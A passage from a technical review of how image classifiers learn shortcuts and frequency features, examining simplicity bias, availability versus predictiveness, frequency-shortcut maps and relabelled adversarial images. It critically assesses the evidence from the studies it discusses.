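Real images also contain content that has nothing to do with the label, and this can reverse the result. Suppose that this content adds random variation with standard deviation σ_L along the coarse pattern and σ_H along the fine one. The first training step still gives contributions in the ratio a_L² to a_H². After full training, the weights settle at the single best least-squares solution, where the ratio is

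$$\frac{a_L^2}{\sigma_L^2}:\frac{a_H^2}{\sigma_H^2}$$

The ratio a/σ measures how far a pattern stands out from its background, and it also determines how well the pattern predicts the label. A coarse pattern with amplitude 10 and background variation 10 predicts the right label 84% of the time, while a fine pattern with amplitude 1 and background variation 0.5 does so 98% of the time. The table gives each pattern's share of the average output in the linear model.

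| Images | Point in training | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No background | Any | 99% | 1% |
| No background, rescaled | Any | 50% | 50% |
| With background | First step | 99% | 1% |
| With background, rescaled | First step | 38% | 62% |
| With background | Fully trained | 20% | 80% |

Without rescaling, the model's slowest direction takes about 270 times as long to learn as its fastest. An experimenter who stopped training early would conclude that the model relies on the coarse pattern, but with longer training it would mostly follow the fine one. Neither result would show a preference for a spatial frequency in itself.

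This may help explain why networks trained on unlearnable examples learned some real content before their accuracy collapsed. The linear model would likewise learn a planted checkerboard late and then rely on it heavily.

The model leaves out much about real images and networks. Its patterns always occupy the same position, whereas fur and grass shift from picture to picture, and a linear detector for a shifting wave averages out to zero. Batch normalisation amplifies faint responses inside a network, which partly offsets the disadvantage of faint patterns, but depth can increase that disadvantage. The weight-decay penalty that Godfrey and colleagues derived for a two-layer linear convolutional network is proportional to |w_L| + |w_H|. Producing an output of 1 adds 0.1 to this sum through the coarse pattern and 1 through the fine one, so without background variation the solution with the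 smallest penalty ignores the fine pattern. The model's calculation is best used to predict the effect of amplitude alone. The next section covers tests of the order of learning in actual networks, using synthetic images with class information in chosen frequency bands.

### Contests between simple and complex features

Besides amplitude, a useful pattern's complexity may affect whether a network learns it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this with datasets in which several features predicted the label but differed in complexity. They defined a feature's complexity as the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so it needs one piece. In a "slab" feature, the classes occupy alternating intervals along a line,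 so seven intervals need six pieces.

One study tested which features a network used by replacing one feature in each test example with the same feature from a random example. If accuracy fell to 50%, the network depended on that feature, and if the outputs didn't change, the network ignored it. Networks trained on one linear feature and many slab features used only the linear one, even when there were 249 slab features, each a perfect predictor. Networks trained without the linear feature learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy.

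The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs didn't change their answers. The photographs were also predictive, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. But the digit was both simpler and more predictive, so this experiment doesn't show that networks will rely on a simpler pattern when doing so makes them less accurate.

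In another experiment, they added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, and left the seven-interval slab features able to predict all of them. Fully connected networks of six sizes still relied only on the linear feature, and reached 94% to 95% test accuracy when 100% was possible. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not make the networks use the complex features, and neither did adversarial training or combining several networks.

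"Simple" here has no fixed relation to spatial frequency. The detector for a one-pixel checkerboard is linear, so by this definition the checkerboard is as simple as a broad patch of light. It becomes less simple if its position varies. Shifting the checkerboard by one pixel swaps its black and white squares and reverses the sign of the detector's score, whereas the same shift barely changes a slow wave. Flipping a 32-pixel-wide image from left to right also reverses the sign of the checkerboard's score. If cats carry the checkerboard in either version and trucks carry none, the cats' scores lie on both sides of the trucks', which is a slab feature with three intervals.

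The network's design can remove this difficulty. As a small convolutional filter moves across the checkerboard, its responses alternate in sign in both versions, so keeping the positive responses and averaging them gives almost the same value for each version. A pattern that is complex for a fully connected network can thus be simple for a convolutional one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that earlier work had no general definition of a feature and therefore used partly artificial datasets. They defined features rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer, so there is still no agreed way to rank the patterns in a photograph by simplicity for a deep convolutional network.

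### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared features closer to those in photographs. They generated pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and made two of these features agree perfectly with the label. After training, they measured how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the network's internal responses. AlexNet and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks, represented colour better than shape and shape better than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights, so training mainly strengthened the features that were already easiest to read.

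The textures could be told apart within a square of 10 by 10 pixels, while the shapes filled an area of up to 128 by 128. Networks therefore favoured the coarser of two equally predictive features. This is evidence against a general preference for fine patterns, but it is limited because the shapes and textures were not matched for contrast. Reading a feature from a network's responses also doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose a label.

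A simpler experiment, using lists of 32 zeros and ones, directly tested which features networks use. Half of each list carried an easy feature that a linear model could extract. The other half carried a hard feature that depended on whether exactly one of two entries was 1. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but networks already preferred the easy one when it agreed only 80% of the time. The networks had only 256 training examples, and more data might have changed this preference.

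### Varying predictive value and availability separately

These experiments show that a network can rely on the less predictive of two features, but not how available that feature has to be. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) designed a dataset in which they could set predictiveness and availability independently. Each example has two hidden values, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The further apart the classes are on a value, the better it predicts the label. The researchers then multiply each value by an amplitude and add it to a 100-dimensional input along its own random direction, so changing the amplitude changes a feature's availability but not how well it predicts the label.

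Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, because it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtracted an ideal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's, giving a bias score where 0 is ideal and 1 is the maximum. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the one with the larger amplitude. They could also favour a shortcut that was right only 85% of the time if its amplitude was 64 times that of the core feature. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in non-linear networks than in linear ones.

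The paper also derives a formula for very wide networks with two layers and ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a is a feature's amplitude and μ is the distance of each class average from the boundary, in units of the spread within a class, the network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2>a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

A feature that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28. By this rule, the network favors the weaker predictor once its amplitude is about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. The derivation approximates the ReLU kernel and assumes that examples within a class hardly differ, so the exact threshold probably doesn't apply to real networks. But the formula shows how a modestly larger amplitude could make up for meaningfully lower accuracy.

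The 99% and 1% shares derived above are consistent with another theorem in the paper, under which linear networks have no availability bias. Bias in that theorem is the difference between a network's output before and after one feature is rescaled, ignoring any change in overall size. A linear network's two outputs differ only in size, so the measure is zero for every pair of amplitudes. The linear predictor in that theorem still gives the features shares of a₁²μ₁² and a₂²μ₂², as in the first training step above. In the experiments, noisy features also gave linear networks a single best solution that depended only on predictive value, which can explain why their bias was small.

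### Footprint and background detail

In pictures, availability depends partly on area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and encoded the two hidden values in their colours. When both colours predicted the label equally well, ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its size increased. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was the less predictive of the two. The linear calculation also favours larger patterns, because spreading a pattern over four times as many pixels at the same contrast doubles its amplitude. Both a faint grain that covers the whole picture and a blue sky could benefit from their area.

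Their experiment on bird photographs bears more directly on spatial frequency. They pasted landbirds and waterbirds onto pictures of land or water and made the bird type predict the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive of the label, a ResNet-18 became much less accurate on test images in which bird and background disagreed. Its accuracy fell further than an ideal classifier's would have, so the background was more available than the bird.

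They then applied low-pass filters to the backgrounds alone, keeping as little as 2 cycles per image. Networks trained on these pictures relied more on the bird. Fine detail from ordinary photographs had apparently helped make the background available. The result doesn't establish a preference for high frequencies, though, because a blurred background also contains less information about whether it shows land or water. Removing colour from the background or covering part of it had a similar effect. The same changes also affected which feature an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 used when only its last layer was trained on the birds.

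### Recent theory

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects these experiments to the kernel theory. It analyses linear networks whose training data contain a biased attribute that agrees with the label in most examples. The shortcut corresponds to an eigenfunction with a large eigenvalue and contributes more to the output than other features, even after training converges. The paper also reports that shortcuts in real-world data have lower predictive value but higher availability, as in Hermann and colleagues' synthetic examples. Earlier theories mostly explained shortcut learning by the tendency of training to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples.

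Random variation in training may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models each training example as a player that strengthens the part of the network specialised in its feature. In this model, gradient descent on the whole dataset at once favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features. This prediction assumes that networks contain such specialised parts, and in practice small batches do not fully remove the bias towards shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues still found a strong bias with batches of 64, and Shah and colleagues found that the bias persisted when they varied the batch size.

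On both papers' accounts, a high-frequency pattern can be a shortcut if it is large enough, common enough and easy enough for the network in question to extract. Neither paper makes spatial frequency itself an advantage or a disadvantage.

### What a preference claim must hold constant

The two patterns must be equally predictive, and the experimenter should check this by training the same kind of network on each pattern alone. Calculating how often each pattern agrees with the label is not enough, because a network may fail to extract even a perfectly reliable pattern. The two patterns should also predict the label correctly on the same training images, or the network will need both. Area, tolerance to small shifts, the complexity of the required detector and the length of training can each produce an apparent preference for one frequency.

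Contrast is the hardest property to match, because "equal contrast" has two reasonable definitions. Giving both patterns the same amplitude in pixel values favours the fine one, because there is less natural content at its frequency. Making each pattern stand out equally from the content at its own frequency leaves the fine one much fainter, and a linear model would then learn it later. The choice of definition therefore partly determines the result, and an experiment that reports only one comparison doesn't show this effect.

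A more informative test varies the contrast of the fine pattern to find where the network follows each pattern in half of the images where they disagree. In the linear model without background, this balance occurs when the two patterns have equal amplitudes. If a network reached it when the fine pattern had only a third of the coarse pattern's amplitude, differences in amplitude could not explain the result. The experimenter would still have to rule out the surrounding image content and other differences between the patterns before calling the result a preference for high frequencies.

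## Searching for the few frequencies a class depends on

The filtering experiments removed bands chosen in advance, and most of them averaged the results over all classes. If a network relied on a few high frequencies for just one class, such as zebras, those averages would hardly show it. Shunxin Wang and colleagues at the University of Twente (not the Wang and colleagues who split CIFAR-10 images at a fixed radius) therefore searched for the important frequencies one class at a time. *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) proposed a way to find "frequency shortcuts", small sets of frequencies that lead a network to predict a particular class. This use of "shortcut" is looser than usual, because the frequencies may belong to something relevant to the task.

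### Classes made from a single band

Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, first used synthetic images, where they could decide which frequencies each class contained. They divided the spectrum of a 32-by-32 image into four even bands and built one dataset around each band. Every dataset has four classes:

| Class | Bands it contains | Fixed pattern |
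|---|---|---|
| Single-band | only the chosen band | no |
| Patterned | the other three bands | eight diagonal waves, absent from all other classes |
| Three-band | the other three bands | no |
| All-band | all four bands | no |

Each image combines at least eight waves drawn at random. The chance of drawing a wave is proportional to 1/(r + 1), where r is its distance from the centre of the spectrum, so low frequencies are drawn more often.

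The experimenters trained a ResNet-18 and measured each class's F1 score over the first 500 training steps. The F1 score combines precision (the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it) with recall (the share of a class's images that are assigned to it). In all four datasets, the single-band class generally had the highest score in the earliest steps, even when its band had the highest frequencies of the four. The patterned class came next. Three other convolutional networks also learned the single-band class first.

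This is good evidence that networks don't always learn low spatial frequencies first, but weaker evidence that they learned the high frequencies themselves. When the chosen band is the highest, the single-band class is the only one with no low-frequency content, so a network could recognise it by that absence.

A further test suggests that networks did respond to missing bands. Shunxin Wang and colleagues removed two of the four bands from the test images and found that accuracy mostly stayed about the same, which they took as a sign of shortcuts. But there were large exceptions. In the dataset built around the third band, removing the two lowest bands lowered accuracy on the all-band class by 21 to 26 points in three networks. The networks assigned most of the misclassified images to the single-band class, because the images resembled that class without their coarse content.

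The synthetic images also never combine a coarse pattern with an equally predictive fine one, so they don't test the preference claim. They show what determines the order in which a network learns whole classes.

### Why the strongest differences come first

He and colleagues explain this dependence on the data with a result that Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis derived for linear convolutional networks. Let R be the Fourier coefficient of a network's filter at one frequency, and Φ the coefficient, at the same frequency, of a pattern that separates the average images of the classes. In simplified notation, the filter changes at the rate

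$$\frac{d|R|^2}{dt}=c\,|R|^2\,|\Phi|\,(s-a)$$

Here s is the strength of the pattern in the data, a is how much of it the network has learned so far, and c is a constant. The value of a grows fastest at the frequencies where the class averages differ most, whether low or high, and stops growing once it reaches s.

Because |R|² appears on both sides, the growth compounds. If the strongest frequency has grown 10,000-fold by the time learning stops, a frequency with half its Φ has grown only 100-fold. The network therefore ends up with a few dominant frequencies even when weaker ones also carry information.

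The result depends on average images, so it explains little about textures such as a zebra's stripes, which shift from picture to picture and largely cancel out in the average.

### Classes that stand out in photographs

For photographs, Shunxin Wang and colleagues compared the average amplitudes of the ten ImageNet classes in ImageNet-10 at every frequency. At each frequency, a class scores +1 for each other class with a lower average amplitude and −1 for each with a higher one, so its total ranges from −9 to 9.

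Hummingbird pictures had less energy than those of most other classes across almost the whole spectrum, probably because many of them show a small bird against a blurred background. Zebra pictures had more energy at middle and high frequencies. The score doesn't measure the size of a difference, so a tiny but consistent excess counts as much as a large one.

Both classes also stood out early in training. During its first 1,200 steps, a ResNet-18 tested on low-pass and high-pass images generally had its highest precision on zebras and its highest recall on hummingbirds. The precision result suggests that the network had quickly found something distinctive about zebras. The recall result is more ambiguous, because filtering removes energy and so makes pictures of every class more like hummingbird pictures. A network that labelled many filtered images "hummingbird" would have high recall for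 that class without recognising much.

### Ranking frequencies by the loss they cause

To find which frequencies a trained network depends on, Shunxin Wang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from all the images of a class and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They ranked the frequencies by this increase and kept the top 5% as the class's dominant frequency map. They then filtered every test image with the map and measured the true-positive rate, which is the share of the class's own images that the network still recognises, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of other images that it now assigns to the class.

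Their 2022 method removed frequencies cumulatively. According to *DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023), the program tried frequencies one at a time and permanently deleted each one unless the deletion hurt classification too much. The result depended on the order, because if two frequencies carried the same information, the program could delete whichever it tried first and would then have to keep the other.

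Ranking each frequency separately removes the dependence on order but has a different problem with redundancy. If either of two frequencies is enough to identify the class, removing one barely raises the loss, so neither ranks high, even if the network would fail with both removed. This could be common, since photographs carry much the same label information in many frequency bands.

The ranking also tends to favour strong frequencies. Under a 1/f² law, deleting a wave with two cycles across the image changes the pixels ten times as much as deleting one with twenty. Deleting the two-cycle wave would therefore usually reduce a network's performance more, even if the network responded equally to changes of the same size at any frequency. In the maps that keep only the top 1%, the dominant frequencies were mainly those of horizontal and vertical lines. This may be partly because the jump between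 opposite edges of the image adds energy at those frequencies.

This kind of search isn't inherently biased towards fine detail. The maps for Siamese cats consisted more of low frequencies, and cat pictures had more low-frequency energy than those of the other classes. Shunxin Wang and colleagues describe frequency shortcuts as textures, shapes or colours, depending on the data.

### What the maps preserve

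The ordinary ResNet-18 was 92% accurate on whole images. With only the top 5% of frequencies, it still recognised 80% of zebras and 54% of container ships, with false-positive rates of 12% and 19%. The experimenters treat high values for both rates as the sign of a shortcut. The table gives the two rates for three classes, with a separate map for each network. AugMix and AutoAugment vary the training images, and style augmentation replaces their textures with those of paintings.

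| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 80% / 4% |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% | 22% / 1% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% | 34% / 3% |
| ResNet-18 with style augmentation | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 98% / 55% |
| ResNet-50 | 16% / 5% | 70% / 23% | 42% / 4% |
| VGG16 | 6% / 5% | 70% / 42% | 66% / 4% |

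The zebra shortcut appeared in only one of the six networks, although all of them trained on photographs of the same animals. The ship shortcut was more consistent across networks. Style augmentation, a method for making networks rely on shape instead of texture, removed the zebra and ship shortcuts but produced one for Siamese cats. That shortcut was based on coarse shape, so discouraging a network from using texture can leave it with an equally crude rule at low frequencies.

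The false-positive rates are more serious than they look, because test images from other classes outnumber those from the target class nine to one. The percentages imply 50 test images per class. With the ship map, the ordinary ResNet-18 recognised 27 of the 50 ships but also labelled 85 other images as ships, so fewer than a quarter of its "container ship" answers were right. For zebras, 40 of 93 such answers were right, and for Siamese cats, 40 of 56 were.

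The ship frequencies may be so closely tied to the class in the network that they outweigh everything else. But the filter itself may create the resemblance. Keeping only the frequencies of horizontal and vertical lines turns almost any picture into a faint plaid, which may look more like a stack of containers than like anything else the network has learned to recognise. In that case, the false positives show how the network reacts to plaid images and are weaker evidence of how it recognises a ship in an ordinary photograph.

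Results also depend on how many frequencies the map keeps. VGG16 recognised 6% of zebras from the top 5% of frequencies but 68% from the top 10%. For oxen, recognition fell from 76% with the top 1% to 22% with the top 5% and 10% with the top 10%. Adding important frequencies should not make a class harder to recognise. "Ox" was probably the network's default answer to images filtered that severely, since it also gave that label to 36% of the other pictures. The false-positive rate for the cat shortcut after style augmentation also fell, from 55% with the top 5% to 10% with the top 10%.

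Also, 5% of the spectrum is still about 2,500 frequencies on a 224-by-224 image, as many as a low-pass filter of radius 28 keeps. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the lowest 4% of frequencies were enough for most of a network's ImageNet accuracy, so any map that includes enough of them should preserve much of the object.

### Zebras, horses and cats

If a network recognises zebras by their stripes alone, it should label anything with zebra stripes "zebra". The ResNet-18 confidently gave that label to a person in zebra-patterned clothes, and it mistook a horse for an ox. When the experimenters blended the two pictures, its confidence in "zebra" rose. This shows that the network responds strongly to stripes, though it is only one example.

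For a larger test, Shunxin Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-SCT (short for "shortcut tests"), which has ten classes of 70 images each, in seven styles that include paintings, cartoons, sculptures and toys. Each class is paired with one in ImageNet-10, such as horses with zebras, tabby cats with Siamese cats, and fishing vessels with container ships. An answer counts as correct if it names the paired class, so a horse should be labeled "zebra". The ordinary ResNet-18 labeled 3% of horses as zebras, and its average accuracy across all ten classes was 37%.

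The experimenters conclude that the zebra shortcut had kept the network from learning the animal's shape. The low score fits that account, but a network that recognized zebras perfectly could also score low, because stripes are part of what distinguishes a zebra from a horse, and "ox" was available as another label for a large hoofed animal. More importantly, if the shortcut caused the failure, the other five networks should have done better, since their maps had shown little sign of it. None of them scored above 6% on horses.

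The opposite prediction was that a shortcut still present in the new images would raise accuracy and give a false impression of generalisation. The paper reports above-average accuracy for tabby cats and fishing vessels. This was true of fishing vessels in five of the six networks, but of tabby cats only in the network with style augmentation, and by less than half a point. When the new images were filtered with the ship map, the ordinary ResNet-18 showed a general bias towards answering "ship", classifying 21% of fishing vessels and 34% of everything else as ships.

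ImageNet-SCT is weak evidence for the harm claim because it changes the objects and the style of the pictures together and has only 70 images per class. A cleaner test would use pictures of zebras with faded or altered stripes, and compare networks that depend on the stripes to different degrees.

### A hierarchical search

Testing every frequency separately is slow on large images. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 coefficients, or about half that many distinct waves, and each removal requires another pass through the images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* rejects this approach as too costly and groups the coefficients along diagonals of the spectrum instead. To study all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, replaced it with a search that starts with large blocks of the spectrum and moves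 to smaller ones:

1. Divide the spectrum into large patches.
2. Draw many random masks, each of which keeps 60% of the patches.
3. Filter training images of the class with each mask, and find the mask that lets the network classify them best.
4. Divide what that mask kept into smaller patches, and repeat.

The search has six stages, with 500 masks in each of the first three, 1,000 in each of the next two and 2,000 in the last. Each stage keeps 60% of the remaining frequencies, so the search ends with 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%, of the spectrum, close to the 5% in the earlier maps. The search took 198 hours, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for the older method.

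Since each mask keeps many frequencies together, the search can find combinations that work jointly, which the one-at-a-time ranking misses. It can also settle on a poor combination, because frequencies in a patch dropped at an early stage cannot return, and 500 random masks cover only a tiny fraction of the possible choices. When many sets of frequencies would do equally well, which one survives depends on chance. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio repeated the work with three random seeds, which somewhat reduces the risk of reading too much into a single map.

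They scored the final maps on test images that the search had not used. This improves on the 2022 method, which, according to *DFM-X*, used the test set to choose its frequencies.

### Window screens

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio count a class as having a shortcut when the network recognises more than a chosen share of its filtered images. At a threshold of 90%, ResNet-18 had a shortcut for only one of the 1,000 classes, "window screen" (the fine mesh that keeps insects out). It recognised 94% of the filtered images in that class, but only 66% of the same images unfiltered.

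Filtering cannot add information about what a photograph shows, so the 28-point rise needs an explanation. Some pictures of window screens probably also show a garden or a cat behind the mesh, and removing most of the frequencies could suppress these distractions. The filter might also add its own mesh pattern. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) found in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* that most networks label a plain checkerboard "window screen". A mask that leaves a regular grid could therefore produce that label for any picture.

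The false-positive rate would distinguish between the two explanations, but the 2025 criterion uses only the true-positive rate. If the same mask also made the network classify trucks and dogs as window screens, the 94% figure would be weak evidence of how it recognises real window screens.

Even if the network does depend on the mesh, that is hardly a mistake, because a window screen is a fine, regular grid. The result would then support the claim that networks use high-frequency content, but it wouldn't show a shortcut in the usual sense. Reliance on sensor noise shared by the photographs in one class would be a clearer example of a shortcut, but neither paper's search found one.

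### Corrupted images and renditions

The 2025 paper also tested its networks on new kinds of images. Classes with frequency shortcuts did better than others on corrupted photographs, which largely keep their textures, and worse on renditions such as paintings and cartoons, which often change or omit those textures. A network can therefore score well on standard robustness tests by relying on texture. Wang et al. recommend that future benchmarks check for these shortcuts explicitly.

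The pattern makes sense, but it comes from comparing different classes, so it doesn't show that the shortcuts caused the difference. If a class has a distinctive texture, a few frequencies are likely to be enough for a network to recognize it. The network is also likely to still recognize the class under moderate corruption, and to do worse on paintings that leave the texture out. All three results could be due to the objects in the class, regardless of the network.

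Comparing networks on the same classes would help if the networks differed in little else. The 2025 paper compares a ResNet-50 with a compact convolutional transformer, so its networks also differ in architecture. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided this problem by keeping the architecture fixed and varying only the training method. Their results did not support a general link between fine detail and failure.

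### When enough is not the same as used

A dominant frequency map shows which frequencies are enough for the network to classify an image when all others are removed. It doesn't show that the network relies on them in the full image, where it may use other frequencies instead.

In the 2023 paper, Shunxin Wang and colleagues trained a transformer, ViT-B, on ImageNet-10 and tested it on images filtered with the maps from the style-augmented ResNet-18. It recognised 92% of container ships with the ship map, although the ResNet-18 had recognised only 6% with the same map. The researchers present this as evidence that shortcuts transfer between networks, but the ResNet-18 had no ship shortcut to transfer. The transformer also recognised 60% of trailer trucks, with a false-positive rate of 3%, using a map with which the ResNet-18 had recognised only 10%. It could apparently classify many heavily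 filtered images, including some filtered with maps that had been of little use to the ResNet-18.

To test whether a network relies on a class's map, one would remove the whole map from otherwise intact images and compare the drop in recognition with the drop from removing other frequencies of equal energy. The ranking in the 2023 paper is a partial test. It measures the loss from each removal, but it removes frequencies one at a time, so redundant frequencies appear unimportant.

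### Comparing the search with random masks

A search that tries thousands of masks will find some that work well even if the frequencies have no special role. Suppose, for illustration, that random masks of the final size preserve recognition of 10% of a class's images on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between masks. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 2,000 masks would typically preserve about 44%. Scoring the best mask on new images corrects for luck in the choice of images, but it doesn't solve this problem, because some masks push a network towards a given answer and will do so on new images too.

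Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) made the equivalent comparison for pixels in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They repeatedly removed from CIFAR-10 images the pixels that mattered least to the network's confidence, until only 5% remained. A ResNet-18 labelled 94.8% of these images correctly, nearly the same as for whole images. With 5% of pixels chosen at random, it scored 10.1%, about chance level.

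A second ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different random start, labelled only 25.8% of the same reduced images correctly, and four people averaged 19.2% on a sample of them. New networks trained on the selected pixels reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for networks trained on randomly chosen pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the sparse pixels carry a genuine statistical signal. Part of that signal may come from the selection itself, because the program chose pixels that supported the first network's answer, and their positions could reveal that answer.

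Frequency maps are less prone to this problem because all the images of a class share one map. But the map still depends on the class, so the same problem can arise for a whole class. One check would be to run the same search on images from another class, such as looking for a mask that makes the network classify trucks as window screens. If the search succeeds about as often as it does with real window screens, the masks are creating the pattern.

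Neither of the two main papers reports a comparison with random masks. The 2023 paper reports false-positive rates and covers three map sizes and several networks. The 2025 paper separates the images used for searching from those used for scoring and repeats the search with different seeds, but drops the false-positive rate from its criterion. The window-screen result would be much easier to interpret with the safeguards from both papers.

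Other researchers have nonetheless begun to use the maps to measure shortcut learning. He and colleagues averaged both rates over the ten classes and treated lower values as a sign of fewer shortcuts. Their training method lowered the averages from 28.6% and 4.1% to 21.2% and 3.0%. AugMix lowered the average true-positive rate but raised the average false-positive rate, so the two rates can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a network has improved. A lower true-positive rate might also just mean that the network copes less well with filtered images. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how robust the measure is.

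The same gap affects attempts to prevent frequency shortcuts. *DFM-X* filters some of the training images with the map of a different class but keeps their labels, so that those frequencies no longer point to one class. When half of the CIFAR-10 training images were filtered this way, a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 77.5% to 81.4%, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92%. Under a strong adversarial attack with changes of up to 8/255, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 14.2%. However, any training on incomplete spectra might have a similar effect. Jo and Bengio had already found that adding low-pass and randomly masked images to the training set made networks tolerate both, without any search for important frequencies. Training another network with random masks of the same size would show whether the maps contributed anything.

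## Relabelled adversarial images

Filtering experiments and frequency searches require choosing which waves to remove from an image, whereas an adversarial attack makes whichever small changes most alter a trained network's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that these changes often work by altering patterns that predict the label in unaltered images but that people don't notice. They tested this by training a new network on attacked images whose labels looked wrong to people.

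### Useful and non-robust features

The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For some ρ above zero, a feature is ρ-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

where E is the average over the data distribution. High scores then tend to go with one class and low scores with the other. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label when an attacker adds the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ(x):

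$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the usefulness condition with ρ clearly above zero, but its average under attack is negative. A small change to each image is enough to make the score indicate the wrong class.

Neither condition involves people or spatial frequency. A non-robust feature also isn't necessarily a shortcut, because it may still predict the label in images from a new camera or place and fail only when someone deliberately alters the image.

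### Training on seemingly wrong labels

The experiment on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on unaltered images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In the random-label version, the target is any class at random. In the fixed-shift version, it is the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Change the image in 100 small steps to make the trained network assign it to the target class, keeping the total change within a length of 0.5.
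4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their true labels.

A change of length 0.5 moves a typical pixel value by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps, so a person would see an ordinary photograph of a cat with the label "deer". Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and birds. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

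| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that learned only from visible content would do badly on these tests. With random labels, it would have nothing to learn and would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. With the fixed shift, it would learn to label cats as deer and would misclassify nearly every test image.

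In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes are breeds of dog, so a network that always answered "dog" would score 58% if the test images follow those proportions. But a network would not learn to do this from either relabelled training set, because "dog" is no more common than other labels in the random version, and the fixed shift gives the dog pictures a different label.

In the random-label version, only the perturbations link the images to their labels. The test images contain no perturbations, so the new network must have learned patterns that already occur in unaltered images and predict their true classes. This supports the presence claim for patterns that people overlook. It also supports the use claim, because the perturbations were chosen to change the answers of a network trained on clean data, so that network must respond to those patterns. The experiment doesn't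 measure how much of that network's 95.3% accuracy depends on them. Patterns that are enough to predict the class on their own may matter less when the network can also use visible content.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change under such small perturbations. The new network then scored 25.2% with random labels and only 5.8% with the fixed shift. In the fixed-shift version, it gave the shifted label to 65.5% of the test images, so it had mostly learned the visible content with the wrong names. Training on mislabelled pictures with small changes is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

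Other architectures also learned from the ResNet-50's perturbations, and those that learned more were easier to fool with its adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set whose images differ somewhat from the original's, the networks scored 55% after training on random labels and 44% after the fixed shift. These scores are mild evidence against the harm claim for these patterns, but CIFAR-10.1 was built to resemble CIFAR-10 and is a much weaker test than a change of camera.

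A companion experiment removed non-robust features instead of isolating them. Ilyas and colleagues adjusted randomly chosen images until an adversarially trained network represented each one much as it represented a given training image, then gave the adjusted image that training image's label. The new training set should mostly contain features that this network used. A network trained on it in the ordinary way was 85.4% accurate on unaltered images and 48.2% accurate under attacks of length 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5% accuracy under the same attacks. Much of the fragility disappeared along with the non-robust features, which also suggests that ordinary networks use them.

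### Leakage from visible content

A perturbation too small to see can still contain a faint version of a visible feature. For example, an attack that pushes a dog picture towards "aeroplane" may make it very slightly bluer, and a network could learn from this tint to associate blue with "aeroplane".

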